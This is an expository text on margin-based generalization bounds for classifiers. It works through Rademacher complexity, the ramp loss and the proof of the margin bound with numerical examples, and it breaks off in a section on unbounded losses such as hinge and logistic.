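# Margin distributions and the ramp loss in generalization bounds for classifiers

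## What are margins, and what does a generalization bound promise?

A classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "cat" or "truck" to a photograph. Most classifiers, from simple linear rules to deep neural networks, compute a score for each label and output the label with the highest score. The margin of a classifier on an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how close the decision was. Margin theory is the branch of statistical learning theory that uses the margins on the training examples to bound how often the classifier errs on new examples.

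### Training error, true error and a bound for a whole class

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, holds 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships, with 50,000 of them for training. The training error of a classifier is the fraction of the n training examples that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong. The usual set-up assumes that training examples and fresh examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, lay this out for philosophers in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). We can't compute the true error without knowing that distribution, but we can estimate it with a separate test set. A generalization bound puts an upper limit on the true error using the training data alone.

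For a classifier that someone fixed before looking at the data, the ceiling is easy to get. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

true error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the added term is 0.012, or about one percentage point.

This argument fails after training, because the classifier now depends on the data. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Deep learning* that the training error of a classifier chosen to fit the sample is a biased estimate of its true error, and the law of large numbers no longer applies directly. Suppose 1,024 classifiers each label ten two-class examples by coin flips. Each has a true error of one half, but the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 63%. If one does, a training procedure that keeps the classifier with the fewest mistakes will produce a training error of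 zero.

The standard cure is a bound that covers all the candidates at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, every classifier f in a class F satisfies

true error of f ≤ training error of f + penalty(F, n, δ).

Since the inequality holds for every f in F simultaneously, it holds for the classifier that training returns, whatever the training method. The probability δ refers to the draw of the sample, not to any single prediction. If we collected the data afresh many times, the inequality would fail for some classifier in F in at most a fraction δ of those samples. The right-hand side is only an upper bound, so the true error may be far below it. A bound of 1 or more is called vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway.

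For a finite class of N classifiers the penalty is √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ). For the 1,024 coin-flippers, the penalty is 0.70 on ten examples, which is too large for the bound to be useful. On 10,000 examples it is 0.022, not much more than the 0.012 for a single classifier. The penalty grows slowly with the number of candidates because N enters only through its logarithm, but the formula requires N to be finite.

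### Why counting labelings fails for deep networks

A neural network has real-valued weights, so its class is infinite. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis handled infinite classes by counting the patterns of two-class labels that a class can produce on n given inputs. Even an infinite class can produce at most 2ⁿ patterns, and often far fewer. Their measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) quotes the modern form of the bound, in which the penalty is a constant times √(VC dimension / n).

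This works well for small classes, but for neural networks the bound is too large to be useful. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* shows that with W weights and L layers, the VC dimension is at most of order W·L·log W, and that some networks of that size come close to this limit. Even without the factors L and log W, a network with W = 1.65 million weights and the n = 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 gives √(W/n) ≈ 5.7, while the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1.

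Training can reach networks that fit random labels, so we can't assume that the networks it reaches form a much smaller class. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by replacing the training labels with random ones. An Inception network (a convolutional image classifier) with 1.65 million weights fitted the true CIFAR-10 training labels perfectly and scored 85.75% on the test images, with no regularization. With the same training settings, the network also fitted random labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network fitted more than 95% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

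In a counting argument, the penalty depends only on the class, n and δ, so it must be valid for every data distribution, including one with random labels. With random labels, training error is 0 and true error is about 0.90, so the penalty must be at least about 0.90. The same penalty applies to the true labels, so the guarantee there is no better than blind guessing, even though the observed test error was 0.14. Shrinking the class to the networks that training can reach does not help, because training reached the networks for both the random and the true labels.

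More data would not improve the bound based on counting label patterns either, if the network grows along with the sample. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, that is 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network. When all 2ⁿ label patterns are possible, the logarithm of their count is proportional to n and cancels the n in the denominator, so the penalty does not shrink as n grows. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, call this type of analysis "doomed" for networks that can fit all labels.

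Sterkenburg and colleagues report a remark by the statistician Mikhail Belkin that the random-label findings do not yet rule out bounds that depend on the data, such as margin bounds. Two networks with zero training error can have very different margins, so a margin bound can, in principle, give them different upper limits on error.

### Margins in two classes and in many

With two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the classifier compute a single number f(x), whose sign is the prediction. The margin is

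m = y·f(x),

which is positive exactly when the sign is right. With more classes, f(x) is a list of scores, and the margin on an example with correct label y is

m = f(x)_y − max_{j≠y} f(x)_j.

If a classifier gives a picture scores of 2.1 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and −0.4 for "fox", the margin is 0.5 when the picture shows a cat, −0.5 when it shows a dog and −2.5 when it shows a fox. The two-class formula is the special case in which the label +1 has the score f(x)/2 and the label −1 has the score −f(x)/2, so the margin is y·f(x). A margin of zero is a tie, which margin bounds count as an error.

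Suppose a two-class classifier has these margins on ten training examples:

−0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80.

One margin is negative, so the training error is 0.1. The margin distribution holds more: for each threshold t, it gives the fraction of examples with margin at most t. At a chosen positive threshold γ this fraction is the margin error at γ, which charges the classifier for its narrow successes as well as its mistakes. (The ramp loss is a graded version of the same charge.)

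If we double every score, every margin doubles, but the largest score stays the largest, so no prediction changes on these ten examples or on any other input.

| Threshold t | Fraction of margins at or below t | Same fraction after doubling all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Only the row for t = 0 is unchanged. At γ = 0.20 the margin error falls from 0.5 to 0.3 although the classifier has not improved, and multiplying the scores by 100 would reduce it to the training error of 0.1. The scaling problem is that a margin has no meaning unless the scale of the scores is fixed.

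This problem occurs in real networks. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. The raw margin distributions looked alike, although only the network trained on true labels generalized. The weights also kept growing during training after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Margin bounds for networks therefore divide the margin by some measure of the network's scale.

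### From scores to distances

For a linear classifier the right divisor is easy to find. Let f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products of weights and input coordinates, with no offset term. The decision boundary is the hyperplane where f is zero. Starting from a correctly classified x, walk straight toward the boundary. Each unit of distance lowers the margin by ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, so the walk ends after a distance of

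y·⟨w, x⟩ / ‖w‖.

If w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and x = (0.6, 0.3) has label +1, then the output margin is 1.8 + 1.2 = 3 and the distance to the boundary is 3/5 = 0.6. Doubling the weights to (6, 8) doubles the output margin to 6 and the length to 10, so the distance is still 0.6. The two quantities are equal when w has length 1, which is why Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, use only unit vectors and call y·⟨w, x⟩ the margin.

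The distance, or input margin, still depends on the units of the input. Recording pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every distance by 255. Larsen and Schalburg handle this by assuming all inputs have length at most 1. For inputs of length up to R, γ/R replaces γ.

A deep network has no single weight vector, and its scores may change steeply in one region and hardly at all in another. The substitute for ‖w‖ is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs:

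Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs x ≠ x′.

For a linear classifier, the Lipschitz constant Lip(f) of the score is exactly ‖w‖, and dividing a positive output margin m by it gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. For other two-class classifiers, m / Lip(f) is only a lower bound on that distance, because the score must change by m to reach the boundary and moving the input by a distance s changes the score by at most Lip(f)·s. The boundary may be much farther away than this. A network with an output margin of 0.30 and a Lipschitz constant of 50 has a guaranteed input margin of only 0.006, even if the score changes that steeply only in a region far from the example.

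### Rademacher complexity

A margin bound also needs a measure of how rich a class is that takes the size of the scores into account and not just their signs. The usual choice is the Rademacher complexity: how well the class can correlate with random plus and minus signs attached to the sample. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ,

R(F) = E [ max_{f in F} (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal chance and E is the average over these signs. (Strictly, "max" should be a supremum, since an infinite class may have no best member.) If one reads the σᵢ as labels, then σᵢ f(xᵢ) is a margin, and R(F) is the largest average margin that the class can attain on random labels.

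A class of ±1-valued functions that can fit every labeling has R(F) = 1, the highest possible value. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that R(F) for standard networks must be close to 1.

Linear classifiers with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, on inputs of length at most 1, behave quite differently. The best w points in the direction of Σσᵢxᵢ, so the maximum equals (1/n)‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖. The average of ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖² is Σ‖xᵢ‖², because the cross terms cancel over random signs, and this sum is at most n. The average of a length is never more than the square root of the average squared length, hence

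R(F) ≤ (1/n)·√n = 1/√n.

Bartlett and Mendelson prove the same result with 2/√n, because their definition has an extra factor of 2. The result does not depend on the input dimension. With weight norm up to M and inputs of length up to B, the figure becomes MB/√n. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) takes this rate as the model for what one would like to prove about networks.

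An extreme case shows how this gets past the counting problem. Take n inputs of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Linear classifiers can produce all 2ⁿ labelings of these inputs, so counting labelings gives no useful bound. But for any labels yᵢ, the unit vector w = (1/√n) Σ yᵢxᵢ has a margin of exactly 1/√n on every example, and no unit vector has a larger average margin. With 10,000 examples, a linear classifier can fit random labels perfectly, but only with an average margin of at most 0.01. The ten-example distribution above has an average margin of 0.30. If it came from a unit-norm linear classifier on 10,000 examples, that average would be thirty times the 0.01 achievable with random labels. With only ten examples, random labels allow an average margin of 1/√10, or about 0.32, so an average of 0.30 would not be evidence that the classifier had found a real pattern.

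Rademacher complexity also scales as margins do. Bartlett and Mendelson list the rule that multiplying every function in a class by c multiplies the complexity by |c|. Doubling all scores therefore doubles both R(F) and the margins, and the ratio R(F)/γ stays fixed if γ doubles too.

### Origins

Interest in margins began with linear classifiers. The perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine of around 1960, separates two classes with a hyperplane. If one separating hyperplane exists, there are usually infinitely many, and some generalize better than others. In 1965 Vapnik proposed choosing the one with the widest gap between the classes. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, show that this amounts to finding the shortest w that still gives every training example an output margin of at least 1, since the gap is then 2/‖w‖. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik had extended the method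 to curved boundaries in 1992, and Cortes and Vapnik added "soft" margins for data that no hyperplane separates. They reported good generalization in feature spaces with a billion dimensions, which is hard to explain by counting parameters. Peter Bartlett extended the idea to neural networks. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than …*, considered networks of ℓ layers of sigmoid units (smooth units with bounded output) in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most A. For inputs with d bounded coordinates, the true error exceeds the fraction of training examples that are wrong or too close to zero by at most roughly (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √(log d / n), where c is a constant. The bound does not depend on the number of units, so it can hold for classes whose VC dimension is infinite. But it depends strongly on depth.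 If cA is 2, five layers contribute a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000.

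## How does the ramp loss turn margins into a guarantee?

Rademacher complexity measures how freely the scores of a class can vary, but a guarantee has to be about mistakes. Connecting the two requires a loss that is never smaller than the error count and that changes gradually with the scores. The ramp loss meets both conditions, though it introduces a factor of 1/γ into the penalty.

### Why the error count does not work

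The error count is 1 when the margin m is at most 0, and 0 when m > 0. Between margins of 0 and 0.001, it changes by 1, which is 1,000 times the change in the margin. Between 0 and 0.000001, the ratio is a million. The error count therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and a class whose scores barely vary can still make mistakes in every possible pattern.

In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs of length 1, all at right angles to one another, the scores of the linear classifiers with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 have a complexity of only 0.01. But for any random signs σᵢ, the class contains a classifier that errs exactly where σᵢ = +1. The average of σᵢ times the error count is then the fraction of plus signs, which is 1/2 on average, so the error counts have a complexity of 1/2. The bound derived below includes a penalty of twice the complexity, which is 1 here and makes the bound vacuous.

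Counting margin errors at γ instead does not help, because that count jumps too, at γ instead of at zero.

### The ramp loss and the margin distribution

The ramp loss replaces the jump with a straight slope between 0 and γ:

ℓ_γ(m) = 1 if m ≤ 0,
ℓ_γ(m) = 1 − m/γ if 0 < m < γ,
ℓ_γ(m) = 0 if m ≥ γ.

With γ = 0.2, a margin of 0.05 costs 0.75 and a margin of 0.15 costs 0.25. The Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. No other loss that falls from 1 at zero to 0 at γ can have a smaller one, since it has to drop by 1 over a distance of γ. (Smooth curves can do the same job with a somewhat steeper slope.)

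For every margin, the ramp loss lies between two counts, as Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, note:

error count ≤ ramp loss ≤ margin error count at γ.

Averaging preserves both inequalities. By the left one, the true error is at most the true ramp risk on the data distribution. By the right one, the empirical ramp risk is at most the margin error at γ on the training set. Replacing the empirical ramp risk with the margin error therefore gives a weaker bound, but one that uses a plain count.

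The ramp risk also has an exact relation to the margin distribution. Let D(t) be the value of the margin distribution at t. Pick a threshold t at random between 0 and γ, and charge an example 1 if its margin is at most t. An example with m ≤ 0 always pays, an example with m ≥ γ never pays (except in the zero-probability case t = γ), and an example in between pays with probability (γ − m)/γ = 1 − m/γ. These are the values of the ramp loss. Averaging over the examples gives

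ramp risk at γ = (1/γ) ∫₀^γ D(t) dt.

The ramp risk is the average value of the margin distribution D between 0 and γ. For the ten margins −0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, D takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 between 0 and 0.2, each over an interval of length 0.05. The ramp risk at γ = 0.2 is therefore their average, 0.25. The margin error at 0.2 is twice as large because it counts all five examples with margins up to 0.20 as full errors, while the ramp loss counts the examples at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 only in part and the one at 0.20 not at all. Since D never decreases, the ramp risk never decreases as γ grows.

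### From the training set to new data

The derivation below follows the textbook proof in Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), *Mathematics of Data Science*. Fix γ before seeing the data. Write L(f) for the true ramp risk of a classifier f and L̂(f) for its empirical ramp risk. We want a ceiling on

G = max over f in F of ( L(f) − L̂(f) ),

the worst underestimate anywhere in the class.

G depends on the sample, but no single example matters much. The ramp loss lies between 0 and 1, so replacing one example changes every L̂(f) by at most 1/n, and therefore changes G by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, a function of n independent examples with this property exceeds its mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this probability to δ/2 and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

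G ≤ E[G] + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

This is the concentration step. What remains is the mean, E[G], which still contains the unknown true risk.

Symmetrization removes it. Imagine a second sample of n examples from the same distribution, usually called a ghost sample, with margins mᵢ′. The true ramp risk of f is the average of its empirical ramp risk over all possible ghost samples. Since the maximum of an average is never more than the average of the maximum,

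E[G] ≤ E [ max_f (1/n) Σᵢ ( ℓ_γ(mᵢ′) − ℓ_γ(mᵢ) ) ].

Exchanging example i with its ghost flips the sign of the i-th term but leaves the expectation unchanged, because both come from the same distribution. We can therefore put a random sign σᵢ in front of each term without changing the expectation. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so the expectation is at most the sum of two parts, one for the ghost sample and one for the real sample. Each part equals the expected Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses, so E[G] is at most twice that complexity.

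This complexity is an average over all samples, and only one sample is available. Its value on that sample also moves by at most 1/n when one example changes. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the average exceeds the observed value by at most √(ln(2/δ)/2n). The excess counts twice because the complexity does. Adding the deviation from the concentration step makes three copies in all:

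L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2 R(ramp losses) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ) for every f in F.

The logarithm contains a 2 because two steps of the argument can each fail with probability δ/2. Bartlett and colleagues' paper on spectral norms has ln(1/δ) in the main text and ln(2/δ) in the proof. The argument here supports ln(2/δ). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.041, and the misprinted ln(1/δ) would make it 0.037.

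### The contraction step

So far the argument has used only that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and it would work equally well for the error count. The slope matters when we replace the complexity of the losses with the complexity of the scores. The tool is Talagrand's contraction lemma. Applied to the ramp loss, it gives

R(ramp losses) ≤ (1/γ) · R(F).

The proof removes the ramp from one example at a time. Hold the signs σ₁, …, σₙ₋₁ fixed, and let u(f) be the sum of σᵢ ℓ_γ(mᵢ(f)) over the first n − 1 examples, where mᵢ(f) is the margin of f on example i. The last sign is +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Averaging over it gives

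½ max_f [ u(f) + ℓ_γ(mₙ(f)) ] + ½ max_g [ u(g) − ℓ_γ(mₙ(g)) ].

The two maxima may choose different classifiers, so this equals

½ max_{f,g} [ u(f) + u(g) + ℓ_γ(mₙ(f)) − ℓ_γ(mₙ(g)) ].

Because the ramp has slope at most 1/γ, the difference of the two losses is at most |mₙ(f) − mₙ(g)|/γ. The absolute value is harmless. If mₙ(f) is the smaller margin, exchange the names f and g. The sum u(f) + u(g) stays the same and the difference becomes positive. So the expression is at most

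½ max_f [ u(f) + mₙ(f)/γ ] + ½ max_g [ u(g) − mₙ(g)/γ ],

which is the average over σₙ of max_f [ u(f) + σₙ mₙ(f)/γ ]. The ramp has gone from the last example, and a factor of 1/γ has taken its place. Doing the same for the other n − 1 examples leaves (1/γ) times the complexity of the margins. With two classes the margin is yᵢ f(xᵢ), and σᵢyᵢ is just another fair random sign, so the margins have the same complexity as the scores.

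For the 10,000 inputs at right angles, the step limits the complexity of the ramp losses at γ = 0.15 to 0.01/0.15, or about 0.067, compared with 0.5 for the error counts. A linear classifier fits random labels with margins of only 0.01, where the ramp loss is still close to 1.

Since the true error is at most the true ramp risk, the steps combine into the basic margin bound. For a fixed γ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

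**true error ≤ empirical ramp risk at γ + (2/γ) · R(F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).**

Doubling every score no longer gains anything, because R(F) doubles as well.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, on inputs of length at most 1, has the ten margins above, and each margin represents 1,000 of the n = 10,000 training examples. Then R(F) is at most 1/√n = 0.01, so the complexity term is at most 0.02/γ. With δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.041 at any threshold.

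| γ | Margin error | Ramp risk | Complexity term | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The training error is 0.10, and the best guarantee in the table is that the true error is at most 0.37. This guarantee is weak but nontrivial, and it holds in any number of dimensions. Using the margin error instead of the ramp risk gives a bound of about 0.44 at best, at a threshold just under 0.10.

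A small γ keeps the ramp risk close to the training error but makes the complexity term large, and a large γ does the reverse. The balance point follows from a simple rule. Between two neighbouring margins, the ramp risk and the complexity term add up to

D(γ) + ( 2R(F) − S/n ) / γ,

where S is the sum of all positive margins up to γ. D(γ) is constant there, so raising γ lowers the bound as long as S is below 2n·R(F) and raises it afterwards. To find the best γ, add up the positive margins from the smallest upwards and stop at the one that brings the total to 2n·R(F). Here the target is 200. The thousand margins of 0.05 contribute 50, those of 0.10 bring the total to 150, and those of 0.15 bring it to 300. So γ = 0.15 is the best choice over all thresholds, not just those in the table.

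The target grows only as √n, while the sum of the margins grows as n, so the best γ shrinks as n grows. For the same margin distribution, the best γ is 0.30 and the bound is 0.67 with 1,000 examples, and the best γ is 0.05 and the bound is 0.14 with a million.

If every training margin is at least γ, the ramp risk is zero and only the bound's other two terms remain. Bandeira and colleagues use this case to explain the support vector machine, whose training margins are all at least 1 when a hyperplane separates the data. If γ = 1, the weight vector w has norm at most B, and the inputs have length at most 1, then the complexity term is 2B/√n. A shorter w therefore means a smaller bound, provided B was fixed in advance.

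### The 2002 papers and their constants

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, proved this kind of bound for two classes and any Lipschitz loss that is at least the error count. Their proof has the same three steps. They use the ramp, a special case, to compare training error with true error in both directions. A mirrored ramp, falling from 1 at −γ to 0 at zero, is never more than the error count, so the same argument gives a lower limit on the true error. For the ten margins and a million examples, the mirrored ramp with γ = 0.1 gives a lower limit of 0.076. This limit and the upper limit of 0.14 each hold with 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the lower limit is below zero and therefore uninformative.

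Bartlett and Mendelson restated the upper bound, crediting Koltchinskii and Panchenko, and extended the method. Their version covers any loss between 0 and 1 and any kind of output, including lists of scores, as long as some Lipschitz function dominates the loss. They also proved that one sample and one draw of random signs give a good estimate of a class's complexity when n is large, though the estimate requires finding a maximum over the class, which may be hard. They wrote out the ramp bound for kernel methods, which are linear classifiers in a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions.

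The constants in these early versions were larger. Both papers define Rademacher complexity with an absolute value around the sum, and the contraction lemma for that definition adds an extra factor of 2. In the notation used here, the complexity term is (4/γ)·R(F). With that term, the best bound for the ten margins and 10,000 examples is about 0.46.

Bartlett and Mendelson's kernel theorem gives a looser bound because its last term is (8/γ + 1)·√(ln(4/δ)/2n). They replace the average complexity with the observed one for the scores, so the factor 1/γ then multiplies the deviation as well. The proof above makes this replacement for the ramp losses, before the contraction, so the deviation does not depend on γ. On the example, their theorem gives 0.79 at the best threshold, more than twice the 0.37 above.

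The bound is slightly tighter for linear classifiers. R(F) is at most 1/√n for every sample of inputs with length at most 1, so its average over samples is also at most 1/√n, and the second use of McDiarmid's inequality is unnecessary. The last term shrinks to √(ln(1/δ)/2n), or 0.012, and the bound falls from 0.37 to 0.35.

### Choosing γ after seeing the data

Picking the best row of the table after seeing the margins slightly overstates the guarantee. The bound holds with probability 0.95 for one threshold fixed in advance, and choosing among several thresholds gives it more chances to fail.

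We can choose the threshold γ after seeing the data if we pick it from a short list fixed in advance. Suppose we list the ten values 0.05, 0.10, …, 0.50 and allow each bound a failure probability of δ/10. The chance that any of the ten bounds fails is then at most δ, so we may use whichever is smallest. Only the last term of the bound changes, from 0.041 to 0.052, which raises the bound at γ = 0.15 from 0.374 to 0.385.

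To cover every γ between 0 and 1, Koltchinskii and Panchenko use the infinite list 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The failure probability allotted to the k-th threshold falls as 1/k², so the total stays finite. Any γ lies above some threshold on the list that is at least half as large. Moving down to that threshold cannot increase the ramp risk, and it increases 1/γ by a factor of at most 2. The bound therefore holds for all γ at once if we double the complexity term and add

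√( ln log₂(2/γ) / n ).

For n = 10,000, the added term is only 0.011 at γ = 0.15 and 0.017 at γ = 0.000001. The doubling raises the bound more, but a list with finer steps reduces this effect. Koltchinskii and Panchenko remark that any factor above 1 can replace the 2, with a slightly larger logarithmic term. In practice, one can also evaluate the bound at the listed thresholds instead of using the general formula. If the k-th threshold gets a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)), which adds up to δ over the whole list, the bound for the ten margins is 0.39 at γ = 1/8.

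Being able to choose γ after seeing the data can also help in a proof. Bartlett and Mendelson treat a decision tree as a weighted vote of its leaves, and choose the weights and the ramp's slope after seeing how many training examples reach each leaf. In the resulting bound, a leaf that few examples reach adds no more to the penalty than the fraction of training examples it classifies correctly.

Some authors fix a fraction of the examples instead of a threshold. Zhu and colleagues choose a fraction q and set γ to the smallest value that at least a fraction q of the training margins do not exceed. Their bound is q plus a complexity term divided by this γ, plus small terms like those above. They recommend q of 0.9 or more, which makes the bound useless as a limit on the error, but they use it to follow the rise and fall of test error during training. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits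 of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, train small networks to add numbers modulo p and report the margin at the 0.5th percentile rather than the minimum, which a few outliers often determine. Ignoring the lowest 0.5% of margins adds only 0.005 to the bound, while the larger γ may reduce the complexity term by much more.

### Is the factor 1/γ necessary?

Koltchinskii and Panchenko showed that, in general, it is. They used an infinite list of classifiers. Each classifier is right or wrong on each example according to a fair coin flip, so its true error is one half. The k-th classifier's scores are ±1/√(2 ln(k+1)), whose size shrinks slowly as k grows, and the complexity of the whole class is of order 1/√n.

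With infinitely many coin-flippers, some classifier gets all n training examples right. But finding one usually takes a search through about 2ⁿ candidates, and classifiers that far down the list have scores of only about 0.85/√n. If γ is just below this value, the classifier has zero ramp risk, so the complexity term alone must account for its true error of one half. R(F)/γ can do this because R(F) and γ both shrink as 1/√n, which keeps their ratio constant. If the factor multiplying R(F) grew more slowly than 1/γ, the term would tend to zero as n increased, and the bound would be false.

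The example rules out a better factor that holds for every class. Sharper rates are possible for particular classes and when training error is low, and Koltchinskii and Panchenko prove some of them in the same paper.

### More than two classes

With K classes, if no score moves by more than ε, the correct score falls by at most ε and the best rival rises by at most ε, so the margin changes by at most 2ε. For example, moving each score by 0.1 can reduce a margin of 0.5 to 0.3 but no further. Bartlett and colleagues prove as a lemma that the margin is 2-Lipschitz in the scores, so the ramp loss is (2/γ)-Lipschitz in the scores.

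Concentration and symmetrization carry over unchanged, since they use only the range of the loss, but the contraction step doesn't because it handles one number per example and there are now K. How much this loosens the bound varies widely between proofs.

The simplest approach adds up the complexities of the K scores. Bartlett and Mendelson do this for any Lipschitz function of a list of scores, using random normal numbers in place of random signs. Zhu and colleagues state a similar bound for the ramp loss, whose complexity term is 4K/γ times the complexity of a single score. For ten classes, γ = 0.15 and a complexity of 0.01, that term is 2.7. Reducing it to the two-class term of 0.13 would take 400 times as much data. The history of this step is unclear. *Tight Risk Bounds for Multi-Class Margin Classifiers* (2015) presents its own bound, which is linear in K, as an improvement on a quadratic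 one in Koltchinskii and Panchenko's paper, but *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (2019) lists that earlier bound as linear.

Adding up the complexities gives an unnecessarily loose bound if the scores share a joint constraint. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, proved a contraction lemma for lists of scores. It gives every score of every example its own random sign and introduces a factor of √2 times the Lipschitz constant, measured in Euclidean distance. Take linear scores ⟨w_k, x⟩ with Σ‖w_k‖² ≤ 1 and inputs of length at most 1. The calculation that gave 1/√n for two classes now gives √(K/n), which is √K times larger, because there are K times as many random signs.

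Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*, reduced the bound's dependence on the number of classes, K, to a logarithm for a standard multiclass support vector machine. Their proof uses the fact that the loss is Lipschitz with respect to the largest change in any score, which is a stronger property than being Lipschitz with respect to Euclidean distance. With 1,000 classes, a factor of K is 1,000, a factor of √K is about 32 and a factor of ln K is about 7, so the choice of proof can determine whether a bound is vacuous.

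For classes with no such shared constraint, Foster and Rakhlin (2019) found in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* that the factor multiplying the complexity of a single score depends on how we measure that complexity. The factor is of order K if we use the complexity on the actual sample, and of order √K, up to logarithms, if we use the largest complexity over all possible samples of size n.

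They also give an example where the factor K is unavoidable. The sample consists of K distinct inputs, each repeated n/K times, and the k-th score is nonzero only on the k-th input, where it may be +1 or −1. Each score has small complexity on this sample because it can fit random signs on only n/K examples, but the maximum of the scores can fit the signs on all K groups at once. If the sample instead repeated a single input n times, the corresponding score would have a much larger complexity, which is why the worst-case version needs only a factor of √K.

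*Tight Risk Bounds for Multi-Class Margin Classifiers* gives a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of multiclass margins, and concludes that a factor smaller than K is hardly possible when no constraint links the scores of different classes. The logarithmic result does not contradict this, because it additionally assumes a norm constraint on all the weights jointly.

Bartlett and colleagues avoid the contraction step by approximating all of the network's scores at once with a finite set of candidates, then bounding the complexity of the ramp losses directly from the size of that set. The number of classes then appears only inside a logarithm, through the width of the widest layer, although extra classes can still increase the norms of the last layer's weights. They say that covering the scores this way seems essential for removing the explicit dependence on the number of classes, and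 leave open whether a proof using only Rademacher complexity could achieve the same result.

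## What other losses can take the ramp's place?

The proof of the basic margin bound uses only three properties of the ramp loss: it is never below the error count, it is bounded, and its slope is limited. Any loss φ of the margin with these properties will do. If φ takes values between 0 and b and has Lipschitz constant D, the same steps give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every f in F,

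true error ≤ average of φ on the training set + 2D·R(F) + 3b·√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For the ramp, b = 1 and D = 1/γ.

### Losses without a ceiling

Most classifiers are trained on losses that have no upper limit. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, boosting uses the exponential loss, and neural networks mostly use the logistic loss or its multiclass form, cross-entropy. The table compares these losses with the ramp at γ = 0.15, for a linear classifier whose margins lie between −1 and 1. The last column gives the average loss on the ten margins of the running example.

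| Loss | Formula | Largest value | Largest slope | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | see above | 1 | 6.7 | 0.20 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m/γ) | 7.7 | 6.7 | 0.27 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−m/γ)) | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0.41 |
| Exponential | e^(−m/γ) | 786 | 5,200 | 0.41 |

All four lie above the error count. The logistic loss does so only because its logarithm has base 2; with the natural logarithm, it would be 0.69 at a tie, where the error count is 1. The exponential loss also fails the slope condition, because it gets steeper without limit as the margin falls.

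One remedy is to limit the scores, as the table does, and use the loss's largest value as b. This loosens the bound considerably. For the hinge loss with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term rises from 0.041 to 0.31.

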